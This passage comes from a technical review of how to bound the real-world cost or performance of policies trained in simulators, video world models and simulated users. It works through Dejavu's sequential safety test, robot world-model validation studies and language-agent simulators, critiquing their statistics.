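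Dejavu is meant to update a policy indefinitely, so it cannot use the same error probability for every test. Tangri and Calliess fix a lifetime error budget α and release it in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. All tests against the same baseline use one share, which Dejavu divides among them before it collects the baseline's data, because a significance level chosen after seeing the data would invalidate the test. If Dejavu rejects a candidate policy, it keeps the episodes for testing the next one.

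When a candidate passes, its test level carries over to the first test under the next baseline. This does not exceed the error budget. If the promoted policy is safe, its test made no error, so the level is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later errors do not make that failure more probable.

With α = 0.075 and ten promotions in a row, the tenth test has a level of 4.2%, compared with 0.07% if each test received only its own share of α. The minimum number of episodes grows with ln(1/level), so using the 0.07% level would more than double it. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is guaranteed to be at most α plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe.

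This guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy, because the costs come from real episodes and the weights are computed from the two policies. Accuracy does affect the slack, which is how far a policy's real cost falls below the limit. Training in a simulator that underestimates costs produces policies whose real costs are close to the limit or above it. A policy just below the limit needs a great deal of data to pass, and a policy above it should be refused however much data there is. A very bad simulator could therefore leave the operator with the old controller indefinitely.

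### Three benchmarks and their "production" environments

Tangri and Calliess call the real environment "production", but in their experiments it is a second simulator with different settings. They deliberately made the training simulator optimistic.

| Benchmark | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | How "production" differs from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, mostly lower mass and damping |
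| PointGoal | Entering a hazard region | 8 | Stronger motors, different mass, lower damping, actions delayed by one step |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Success setting of 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 |

The experiments used 20 random seeds per method. Dejavu had a lifetime error budget of 0.075 plus 0.025 for certifying the initial policy, for a total of 0.1. The paper reports that Dejavu met this guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. It used 9.6 million production steps per run on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8.7 million on PointGoal and 0.8 million on IcyLake. At fifty decisions a second, a real robot would take 53 hours to complete 9.6 million steps.

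CPO, which trains directly in production and limits only the size of a violation at each update, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It trained without production data, although the researchers chose its penalty weight by trying several values on three production seeds. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. Its candidate policies came from 64 real episodes per round rather than from simulator training, so the comparison does not show how much of Dejavu's advantage comes from its test.

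Twenty seeds are also too few to check the 10% guarantee itself. Even 20 runs without an unsafe deployment would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

IcyLake does not fit the test condition as printed. Its episodes last 100 steps, and by the paper's formula, steps after that could add a cost of 36.6, so no policy could meet a limit of 1.4. The results make sense only if the task ends after 100 steps and no later cost needs to be added.

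### When the assumptions fail

**Bounded weights.** Dejavu's guarantee assumes that the cumulative weight never exceeds the cap. If it does, capping lowers the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. The average capped weight, or *retained mass*, equals 1 only if the cap never took effect. The reported means are 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake, so the assumption failed on all three.

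If the retained mass were 0.80 at every step, the estimated cost on HalfCheetahVelocity could be too low by as much as 20, four times the limit. The same calculation gives 8 for PointGoal, equal to its limit, and 1.3 for IcyLake. These are worst cases, because the calculation assumes that all the missing weight falls on steps with a cost and ignores that less weight goes missing in the early steps, which count most. Still, the formal guarantee does not cover the experiments as run. The evidence that the deployed policies were safe comes from separate evaluations of at least 256 episodes each on the two robot tasks and more on IcyLake. Counting all missing weight as contact would restore the guarantee, but with a retained mass of 0.80 hardly any policy would pass.

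The problem is hard to avoid with continuous actions. Many policies draw each action from a bell curve, as Dejavu's did on two of the benchmarks. If two such curves have the same width and slightly different centres, the ratio between them has no maximum. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) argues that forcing the ratio to have a maximum often restricts the policy too much, and requires only that the weights have a finite variance. For bell curves, the new policy's variance must then be less than twice the old one's. The resulting bound resembles Chebyshev's inequality and depends on the variance of the weights instead of their largest value.

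Keeping the weights below the cap also means each update must be small. Suppose that, in the two-action example over 1,000 steps, the engineers want a cumulative weight of 2.72 to be about two standard deviations from the average on a logarithmic scale. The new policy could then raise the probability of choosing left only from 0.5 to about 0.508. Larger changes are possible if they affect only a few decisions per episode, or if a series of promotions moves the baseline step by step.

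**Known action probabilities.** If the old controller always picks the same action in a given state, its logs don't show what other actions would have done. When the new policy would pick a different action, the recorded episode gets a weight of zero from that step on. If this happens in every episode, the estimated cost is zero and the new policy looks perfectly safe. The engineers should therefore check that the uncapped weights average about 1. The operator could make the logs useful by adding randomness to the old controller, but that would make it a different policy, and someone would have to show that it is still safe.

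*Bootstrapping with Models* also points out that importance sampling is impossible if nobody knows the old policy, as with logs from a human driver. Estimating the driver's probabilities is risky because errors multiply. If each estimate is 1% too high, the cumulative weight after 100 steps is only 37% of what it should be, and the estimated cost shrinks with it.

The test treats baseline episodes as independent draws from one distribution of starting states. A warehouse robot's deliveries rarely meet this assumption, because each one begins where the last ended and the same pallet may still be in the way. Tangri and Calliess list operation without resets as an open problem.

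The candidate must also be independent of the test data. Engineers break this condition if they recalibrate the simulator with the current baseline's logs and then test the new candidate on the same logs. They also break it if they train a more cautious candidate because the first was refused, then test it on the same data. They may, however, plan a series of increasingly cautious candidates before collecting any data and test them in order until one passes.

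**Unchanging dynamics.** A log from summer may not describe a warehouse with wet floors in winter. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) calls the assumption of fixed dynamics and rewards typically false, particularly in digital marketing. Dejavu also relies on this assumption, so the lifetime guarantee does not cover a change in the building that makes the current baseline unsafe.

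### Safety while the policy adapts

Two papers from 2026 prove limits on the cost of a simulator-trained policy that goes on adapting in the real environment. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a policy on many simulated variants. The policy receives a short list of numbers, z, that describes the variant it is in. After deployment, a network estimates z from N real transitions. The theorem says that the real cost is at most

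d + L × (the expected error in z after N transitions),

where d is the cost limit used in training and L is a Lipschitz constant. If L is 10 and the error is 0.3, a policy trained to a limit of 5 could cost 8 in reality. To compensate, the policy at first judges each action by the upper end of its predicted range of costs, and relaxes as the estimate improves.

Unlike Dejavu's test, this bound depends on the simulator. It assumes the real environment belongs to the family of simulated variants, and Han and Feng use simulations to estimate both L and the error in z. The theorem guarantees a safe level of caution only after a minimum number of real transitions, so the first steps depend on calibration in simulation.

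The tests used only simulators, with 64 new environments whose settings were outside the training range, where the theorem does not strictly apply. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the method's average cost was 8.9, compared with 11.2 for SPiDR and 35.9 for domain randomisation. On a driving task with a cost limit of 20, the method averaged 16.8, compared with 18.5 for SPiDR and 21.6 for domain randomisation.

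*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that keeps a safe fallback policy ready at every step. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the fallback takes over after that action. If the sum is below the limit, the new policy may act. If not, the fallback acts.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a discounted cost of 1.5 after 50 steps. If the pessimistic estimate of the fallback's future cost is 5, discounting reduces it to 3.0. The total is then 4.5, and the robot can take the action. If the estimate is 6, the total is 5.1 and the fallback takes over. As the robot collects data, the estimate becomes less pessimistic and the fallback acts less often.

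Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. They assume Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and a model whose uncertainty estimates contain the true dynamics. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of networks, so it can miss an error that all the networks share.

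SOOPER was also tested on a real race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained fallback and met the cost limit throughout learning.

SOOPER needs a safe fallback policy before learning starts. If that policy is trained in a simulator, it must be safe in every environment that the simulator's error bound allows, which is the kind of claim the warehouse engineers set out to prove. They could use the old controller as the fallback instead, but its good record covers only the situations in which it has operated. The new policy may hand over control in the middle of a narrow aisle the old controller never entered, and SOOPER needs a valid upper bound on the old controller's cost from there.

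## How well learned world models predict the performance of real robots and vehicles

The old controller's logs contain no evidence about aisles it never entered. A world model can generate camera images of the new policy driving there, so the warehouse engineers could test the policy on generated video before its first real run. Several groups have tested robot-arm policies this way, and two studies from 2026 report correlations above 0.98 between results in generated video and on real robots. But a high correlation does not bound the gap for one particular policy, which is what the engineers need.

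### From one image to a test score

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests generalist robot policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Each test has four steps.

1. The world model and the policy receive a starting image of a real scene from each of three cameras, two fixed and one on the robot's wrist.
2. The policy outputs a short series of commands. Software converts them into positions of the robot's hand, the form of input that the world model accepts.
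3. The world model generates the next frames. The policy receives the newest frame and chooses its next commands, and the loop continues for 30 seconds of video.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at one frame per second and scores the attempt from 0 to 5.

Each step adds errors. The starting image does not show how heavy a box is or what stands behind it, so the world model has to fill that in. The conversion software assumes that the joints move exactly as commanded. A real arm would stop when it pressed against a shelf, but the calculated arm would continue through it, and the policy would receive the wrong joint positions during the collision.

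In the third step, the world model generates each frame from frames it generated earlier, so its errors accumulate. Jeon and colleagues found that scenes were usually stable until the robot touched something, after which objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape.

The judge, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes. On about 100 videos that people also scored, its scores averaged about one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes labeled a video a success when nothing in the scene had moved. It receives only one frame per second, which is too few to catch brief collisions reliably. A contact lasting 0.2 seconds has only a 20% chance of appearing in any of those frames.

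Developers can reduce the accumulated error by training the world model on frames it generated itself. But the recorded actions then no longer match the generated scenes, so the model can learn to follow actions less closely. RoboWorld's training method starts from real frames instead. It adds noise to each frame and has the model remove part of the noise in a single step, so the model trains on frames that contain some of its own errors. A random share of the frames skip this step and keep all their noise. Jeon and colleagues tested the full method and versions without each kind of frame on a small dataset of a robot pushing objects. They used the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of real and generated videos and is lower when they are more alike. The full method scored 19.3. It scored 29.9 without the partly cleaned frames and 49.3 without the frames that keep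 all their noise.

### Four validation studies

RoboWorld's starting images came from RoboArena, a shared benchmark of tests on real robot arms. Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies in RoboWorld, generating 4,186 videos (about 520 per policy), and compared each policy's average score with its place on the real-robot leaderboard. The videos represent about 35 hours of robot time and took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

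In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a conventional physics simulator with realistic images instead of a video model. To copy a real scene, they filmed it for a few minutes, turned the film into a 3D model and placed a simulated robot in it. They copied six scenes and ran each policy 20 times in every real scene and 50 times in its copy. For comparison, they also tested the policies in Ctrl-World, an open-source video model, and had people score the videos.

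In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model called HF-WM and tested it on six RoboArena policies that had each run in the same 90 real sessions. HF-WM received the starting image and the policy's actions from the real session, and GPT-5 judged whether the generated video showed success.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their video model with another simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, rather than with real robots. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, with both plain and unfamiliar surface textures. Each policy made ten attempts per task and texture type, for 240 attempts in all. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World then generated videos from the recorded actions, and people judged the videos without knowing which model had produced them.

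| Study and test environment | Compared with | Policies | Source of the actions | Pearson correlation | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: PolaRiS, physics simulator | Real robots | 4 models, one in two versions | Policy reacts to simulated images | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene | 0.98 with RoboArena scores |
| Jain and colleagues: Ctrl-World, video model | Real robots | The same | Policy reacts to generated images | – | Rank violation 0.22 |
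| Jeon and colleagues: RoboWorld, video model | Real robots | 8 | Policy reacts to generated images | 0.989 | 0.901 for success rate |
| Tu and colleagues: HF-WM, video model | Real robots | 6 | Recorded in the real sessions | 0.983 | Mean error 2.41 points, rank violation 0.002 |
| Li and colleagues: DreamTrue, video model | Another simulator | 4 | Recorded in the other simulator | 0.964 | Mean error 7.08 points |
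| Li and colleagues: Ctrl-World, video model | Another simulator | 4 | Recorded in the other simulator | 0.860 | Mean error 12.92 points |

DreamTrue's 0.964 is a correlation over the 24 combinations of task, policy and texture, so it mixes differences between policies with differences between tasks. A video model that correctly showed one task to be harder than another would score well on this measure even if its results did not distinguish the four policies.

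### How to read a rank-violation score

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of real and simulated scores follow a straight line. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how much the simulator's ranking mistakes matter. For each policy i, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any policy j that the simulator places on the wrong side of it. With R for the real success rate and N policies, the score is

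(1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × (1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0).

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 50% of real attempts. If the simulator swaps the ranking of only the last two, the score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.07. If it swaps only the first two, the score is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.2. Ctrl-World's score of 0.22 in the PolaRiS study therefore reflects serious ranking mistakes.

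HF-WM's score of 0.002 comes entirely from two policies that the model gave the same success rate, although one had succeeded in one more real session out of 90. The difference of 1/90 counts for one of the two, and averaging over six policies gives 0.002.

Like the rankings discussed earlier, both measures can be perfect even if every simulated success rate is wrong.

### What a correlation of 0.989 leaves open

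Suppose a world model always predicts a success rate of 0.5 + 0.4 × the true rate. The correlation between predicted and true rates is then 1. The model predicts 86% for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, which looks accurate, but it predicts 58% for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time.

The same can happen with collisions. If the world model predicts a cost return of 2 + 0.2 × the real one, a predicted cost of 4 means a real cost of 10, twice the warehouse limit. The gap is 6, but the margin argument allows a gap of at most 1.

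The engineers could correct for the line if they knew it, but they would have to estimate it from a few policies, and a flat line magnifies errors. When the slope is 0.4, an error of 2 points in the reported success rate becomes 5 points after the correction. Even with a steeper line, eight policies give a rough estimate. If their real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.989 with the simulated scores, the usual regression formula gives a 95% prediction interval of about 8 points in each direction for a new policy of average quality.

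These correlations are uncertain because they are based on so few policies. Fisher's transformation, the standard approximation, gives a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 0.998 for RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989, and about 0.84 to 0.998 for HF-WM's 0.983. In PolaRiS's worst scene, the correlation was 0.81 over five policy versions, with an interval of about −0.25 to 0.99. These intervals assume that the policies are a random sample of the policies of interest, but several policies in the PolaRiS study come from the same family of models.

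A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a simulator's errors are independent of the true success rates and have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is about 0.99. If that standard deviation is only 4 points, as it might be among successive versions of one policy, the same simulator's expected correlation falls to about 0.71. A developer checking whether last week's training made a robot slightly worse should expect a correlation closer to the lower figure.

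RoboWorld's main result is also harder to interpret because its 0–5 score does not estimate a success rate. Earlier systems such as WorldGym (2025) had a vision-language model grade each video as a pass or a fail. Jeon and colleagues objected that under this grading a policy fails whenever the world model makes an object disappear. RoboWorld therefore gives a policy 3 points if the video breaks down as the robot first touches the object, and 4 if it breaks down later in the handling.

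These rules ranked the policies better than a plain success rate, which had a correlation of 0.901 with the real leaderboard (95% interval about 0.54 to 0.98). But under these rules, a policy that usually drops the object can earn 3 or 4 points if the video breaks down before the drop, so the engineers could not convert its score into a failure rate. Jeon and colleagues compared the scoring rules on the same eight policies that produced the headline figure, so the advantage of the chosen rules may be smaller on new policies. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.944.

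HF-WM's mean error of 2.41 points is more relevant to the margin argument because it compares success rates directly. It corresponds to a total difference of 13 successes over 540 sessions. This is a good result, but within each policy a wrongly predicted success cancels a wrongly predicted failure, so the model could have mispredicted many more than 13 sessions. The figure is also an average over six policies, whereas a safety claim needs a bound for the one policy the operator wants to use.

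### When the recorded actions reveal the outcome

HF-WM and DreamTrue had an easier task than RoboWorld because they received actions that a policy had chosen while it observed the real or simulated outcome. A robot that misses a cup, for example, may reach for it again instead of moving on to the next object, so the recorded actions contain clues about whether the grasp succeeded.

This setup also requires someone to have run the policy already, so the warehouse engineers could use it to check whether a video model predicts the consequences of given actions, but not to test a policy before its first run. For that, they would need the policy to react to generated images, as in RoboWorld. One wrong frame can then lead the policy to choose an action it would not have chosen in reality.

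Jain and colleagues cite UniSim, which simulates a self-driving car's sensor data, as evidence that realistic reconstructions can be used to evaluate driving policies. However, the 0.995 correlation in the *Sim2Val* driving experiment was for the distance to the nearest vehicle, and the logs from which the simulator reconstructed the scenes already contained much of the information needed to calculate that distance.

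Suppose a new driving policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. If the simulator replays the other cars' recorded paths, the car behind will hit the test vehicle, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. If the simulator instead predicts how the other drivers react, those predictions must also be validated, and the log contains only reactions to the recorded driver. A high correlation on replayed drives is therefore weak evidence about a policy that drives differently.

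### Why PolaRiS found video models unreliable

Jain and colleagues concluded that open video models were not yet reliable enough to evaluate policies in varied scenes. In their tests, Ctrl-World often generated physically implausible events when the robot handled an object, and people found the videos hard to score. They acknowledged promising results in narrower settings, including Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator built on the video model Veo. Less than a year later, RoboWorld and HF-WM reported correlations of 0.989 and 0.983 in the varied scenes of RoboArena. All three studies used the same type of robot arm, so the robot does not explain the difference.

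The newer models may simply be better. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, DreamTrue made far fewer mistakes than Ctrl-World on the same 240 action sequences. In tests by Tu and colleagues, HF-WM generated much more accurate videos than Ctrl-World. The evidence for RoboWorld is weaker. When Ctrl-World ran at its slowest and most thorough setting, RoboWorld's videos were only slightly closer to the real RoboArena recordings by most measures, and slightly worse by FVD. RoboWorld's main advantage was speed, so better images alone probably don't explain its high correlation.

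Averaging over more scenes probably contributed. RoboWorld averages each score over about 520 videos, and Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added trials. A video model may misrepresent one kitchen in a way that favours policy A and another in a way that favours policy B. Such errors partly cancel over hundreds of scenes, but they may not over the six scenes in the PolaRiS study. An operator with one warehouse needs to know the result for that scene more than the average over many.

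Scoring also mattered, since RoboWorld's correlation was 0.901 with the plain success rate instead of 0.989. HF-WM had the further advantage of recorded actions. The range of policies does not explain the disagreement. A wide range can raise a correlation, but the policies in the PolaRiS study also ranged from poor to good.

These explanations could be true together, and the published results do not distinguish between them. A direct test would be to run Ctrl-World and the newer video models in the same six scenes, with each policy reacting to the generated images and the same people scoring all the videos.

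PolaRiS's own high correlations also depend on training the policies further before evaluating them, which matters for a safety claim. Without this training, the policies' scores in the simulator correlated too weakly with their real-world performance to rank them accurately. Jain and colleagues therefore trained every policy briefly on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. This improved the correlation, but too much training worsened it again.

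An experiment with one policy suggests why the extra training helped. Performance did not drop when the policy saw real images and the arm moved as the simulator predicted. It dropped by about 25% over three tasks when the policy saw simulated images and the real arm carried out its actions. The simulator's errors were therefore mainly in the images, not the physics. However, if the operator deploys the original policy instead of the one with extra training, its reward gap includes the effect of that training, which the simulator's accuracy does not bound.

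### Successes that never happened

A video model can show a cup rising even though the robot's gripper closed beside it. Li et al. and Tu et al. attribute such errors to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In those data, an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes, so the model has few examples of what happens after a miss.

Tu and colleagues measured the effect by comparing generated videos with 100 successful and 100 failed real runs. They used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each video and compared those actions with the ones given to the video model. OSCAR, the best of the earlier models on this test, had an average error of 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. HF-WM's errors were almost equal, at 0.328 and 0.336.

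In the RoboTwin test, 144 of the 240 attempts failed. Ctrl-World's videos showed success in 26 of those failures (18%), and DreamTrue's did in 12 (8%). DreamTrue's videos also showed failure in 11 of the 96 attempts that succeeded. DreamTrue therefore predicted 23 attempts wrongly, but its average predicted success rate was only 0.42 percentage points too high because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

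The errors cancel only because failures were common. Suppose DreamTrue had the same error rates for a policy that fails in 2% of attempts. It would miss 8% of the few failures and predict failure in 11% of the many successes, giving a predicted failure rate of about 13%. For a policy that fails in 4% of attempts, the predicted rate would be about 15%. The engineers could correct for these error rates if they knew them exactly, but 12 errors in 144 failures are consistent with a false-success rate from about 5% to 14%.

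Both groups tried to reduce false successes without collecting new failures on real robots. They altered recorded actions so that the gripper would miss or let go, generated videos of the result and rewarded the world model for physically plausible ones. Li and colleagues used human labels to train a network to recognise implausible videos. They tested the world model on 160 altered action sequences, and three people inspected each video. The share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

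When Tu and colleagues rewarded the model only for plausibility, it tended to generate nearly motionless scenes or movements that contradicted the robot's actions. Neither breaks any physical law, so the team had to add a reward for following the actions.

A world model can also predict the wrong success rate even when each of its videos is plausible. If a gripper touches the very edge of a cup, the cup may rise or slip, and a video of either outcome would look realistic. Suppose the cup slips in half of real attempts but in only a tenth of the model's videos. Checking each video for impossible events would not reveal the error. To detect it, engineers have to compare the model's success rate with the rate in real attempts.

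### Good video quality is not enough

Developers usually judge video models by comparing generated frames with recorded ones. The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) compares them pixel by pixel, *SSIM* compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and *LPIPS* compares features that a neural network extracts from the images. These measures can detect blurred or unstable video, but a missed grasp may change only a small part of the picture and so have little effect on the scores.

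The DreamTrue results show that these scores can reveal little about interactions. PSNR and the error rates below come from different sets of actions, because PSNR requires real video and the altered actions have none.

| Video model | PSNR on recorded actions (higher is better) | Implausible interactions with altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 20.7 | 54% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.9 | 7.5% |
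| DreamTrue before plausibility training | 22.7 | 48% |
| DreamTrue after plausibility training | 23.1 | 6% |

GE-Sim 2.0 had the lowest PSNR of these models and one of the lowest rates of implausible interactions. Plausibility training barely changed DreamTrue's PSNR but removed most of its implausible interactions. Ranking the models by PSNR alone would place DreamTrue without plausibility training above GE-Sim 2.0.

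A model that predicts accurately over a short period may not do so over a longer one. Jeon and colleagues found that an earlier model, IRASim, produced reasonable short videos, but its output deteriorated badly over 20 seconds. Engineers therefore need to test a model over the full length of the robot's task.

### Policies and places outside the validation data

The altered actions in the DreamTrue study give some idea of how well a world model handles a new policy that moves differently from those in the training data. Before plausibility training, DreamTrue reproduced recorded runs more accurately than the other models tested, yet nearly half of its videos of altered actions contained an implausible interaction. Performance is harder to predict for policies trained inside a world model, because they can exploit the model's errors. None of the correlations in the table came from policies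 trained in the video model under test.

To test policies in unfamiliar places, Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to turn RoboArena scenes into settings such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. They kept 746 usable images and ran the policies in the resulting videos. The scores correlated at 0.970 with the original leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before deployment in such places.

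But the leaderboard records how the policies performed in ordinary rooms, and no robot had been tested in the edited settings. If dust in a real mine tunnel blinded one policy's cameras and not another's, the true ranking there would change, and matching the leaderboard would count against the world model. The result shows that editing the background hardly changed RoboWorld's ranking, which could also happen if the model ignored the features that make those places difficult.

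A world model can also predict the relative performance of policies well but help little in choosing a single action. Tu and colleagues tested this use in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, after training HF-WM on LIBERO data. At each decision, a policy proposed four action sequences, HF-WM generated a video of each, and another network selected the most promising. The success rate over 90 tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The gain may be small because four proposals from the same policy are often alike, or because the videos or the scoring network did not distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

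For the warehouse, the engineers could treat generated videos as the simulated half of the paired trials described earlier and use real runs to correct their bias. How much this saves depends on how well the videos predict individual runs of one policy. DreamTrue's counts of right and wrong predictions give a correlation of about 0.80 over individual attempts, well below the 0.964 for averages. Even 0.80 may be too high for the warehouse, because it pools four policies and three tasks and relies on recorded actions. The engineers would have to measure the correlation again with their own policy reacting to generated images, and with collisions instead of completed tasks as the outcome.

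## Simulated users, tools and workplaces for language-model agents

Suppose the warehouse operator also uses a language-model agent to answer customers' messages. The agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds, and each refund that breaks company rules incurs a cost. The engineers want to test the agent on simulated customers before it talks to real ones. The margin argument works as before, but the environment model now has to predict what people write instead of where a robot stops.

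### When the state is a conversation

The state includes the conversation so far, the contents of the order database, and what the customer wants and knows. An action is a message to the customer or a call to a tool. The transition consists of the response, such as the customer's reply or the tool's output, and any change to the database. The agent sees only the messages and tool outputs, so two customers with different goals may look identical to it at first.

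A *user simulator* is usually a language model instructed to play a customer. The instructions give it a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and some facts about the order. At each turn, it receives the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message.

Engineers can simulate the tools by running the real software on a copy of the database or by having a language model predict each tool's output. The second way needs no working software, but the predictions may contradict each other. For example, the model might predict that a refund succeeds and then, three turns later, that the order has not been refunded. WebArena, a simulated workplace for testing agents, uses working copies of an online shop, a forum and a site for software developers.

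Here too, total variation distance counts a close match as completely wrong, such as "I would like to return these shoes" in place of "can i send the shoes back". But the engineers can't ignore wording, because it can change what the agent does, as it did when users wrote to tool-calling agents in Chinese.

### A bound for conversations

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a version of the simulation lemma for conversations of H turns. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, the gap is at most

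|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) × δᵢ,  with i running from 0 to H − 1.

Here δᵢ is the L1 distance between the real and simulated distributions of the reply at turn i, averaged over the agent's conversations with real users. The factor H − i is the number of rewards that a wrong reply at turn i can still affect. If δᵢ has the same value δ at every turn, the sum is δ × H(H + 1)/2, which is 28δ for seven turns and 210δ for twenty.

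In the paper's experiments, however, the agent receives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end. The coupling argument used earlier for the robot gives a much tighter bound in this case. If the total variation distance is 0.01 at each of seven turns, the real and simulated conversations differ with probability at most 0.07, so the gap is at most 0.07. The theorem gives 0.56, because δ is twice the total variation distance and the theorem allows for a reward at every turn. With only a final reward, the bound grows linearly with the number of turns rather than quadratically.

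Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for agents that learn from fixed recordings. A recorded customer never reacts to the new agent's mistakes, so the agent cannot practice recovering from them. A simulator provides that practice, but its errors affect what the agent learns.

To reduce those errors, the researchers *calibrate* the simulator by fine-tuning it on recorded conversations. It learns to give a high probability to each message the user sent, given the task, the correct answer, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. The researchers then freeze the simulator and train the agent in conversations with it, each lasting up to seven rounds.

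The two test tasks were helping a user edit a document and guiding a student through a maths problem. The agent was Gemma-3-4B and the simulator was Qwen2.5-7B. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the final document matches a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
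| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training against the uncalibrated simulator made the agent worse at editing than it was before. Wang and colleagues observed that such simulators accept wrong answers and reveal the correct ones too early. An agent that learns to wait for the user to reveal the text would do badly with a user who doesn't reveal it. The other differences are less certain. Each result is an average of three runs, and the variation between runs is larger than the calibrated simulator's lead over recorded conversations in editing or over the uncalibrated simulator in maths.

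No real people took part in these experiments. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in both the recorded conversations and the final tests, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the test user. The results show that calibration can bring a simulator closer to a known target, but they do not show that this simulator resembles people.

### DreamGym: predicting the whole environment

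*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the environment with a language model called an experience model. The system, DreamGym, describes each web page or room as a short text. When the agent acts, the experience model receives the task, the history and a few similar recorded steps. It writes out reasoning about what the action would do, then predicts the next state and the reward. It also generates new tasks by varying those the agent completes only some of the time.

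Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an update made in the experience model improves the agent in the real environment:

real improvement ≥ G − 4γV_max δ/(1 − γ)² − 2 × ( ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² ).

G is the improvement estimated inside the experience model. The next term penalizes changing the policy, where δ is now the largest KL divergence between the new and old policies in any state, and V_max is R_max/(1 − γ). In the last term, ε_R and ε_P are the experience model's largest reward and transition errors in any state. This term comes from applying the simulation lemma twice, once to the old policy and once to the new one.

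Tasks in these benchmarks often take about ten steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.9. With rewards of at most 1, the transition-error term in the bound is then 360 × ε_P. The agent earns at most 1 for completing a task, so an ε_P of 0.003 would cancel the largest possible improvement. Because ε_P is the worst-case error, it would be 1 if the experience model assigned all its probability to the wrong page after even one click. Chen and colleagues write that both errors can be very small in practice, but they support this with GPT-4o's ratings of 100 trajectories for qualities such as consistency, which do not measure ε_P.

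The experimental results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The table shows success rates for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Real steps taken by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real benchmark only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
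| DreamGym, then real benchmark | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, training in DreamGym worked almost as well as training in the benchmark itself, and adding a little training in the benchmark afterwards gave the best result. The zero in the table does not count the data used to train the experience model, which was 3,600 to 5,200 recorded trajectories per benchmark, or 36,000 to 52,000 real steps at about ten steps each.

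The paper's text reports success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results range from 9.1% to 14.5% across agents and training methods. The agent in the table completed 15 of 165 tasks (9.1%), compared with 10 after training in the real benchmark, where the researchers could run only four sessions at a time. All these success rates were measured on the benchmarks themselves, so they show that synthetic experience is useful for training, but not how closely the experience model predicts an agent's real success rate.

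### The same tasks with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures that kind of gap for simulated users by repeating a standard benchmark with people. In τ-bench, an agent helps customers of an airline or an online shop, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, keeping the same GPT-5.2-based agent and scoring program.

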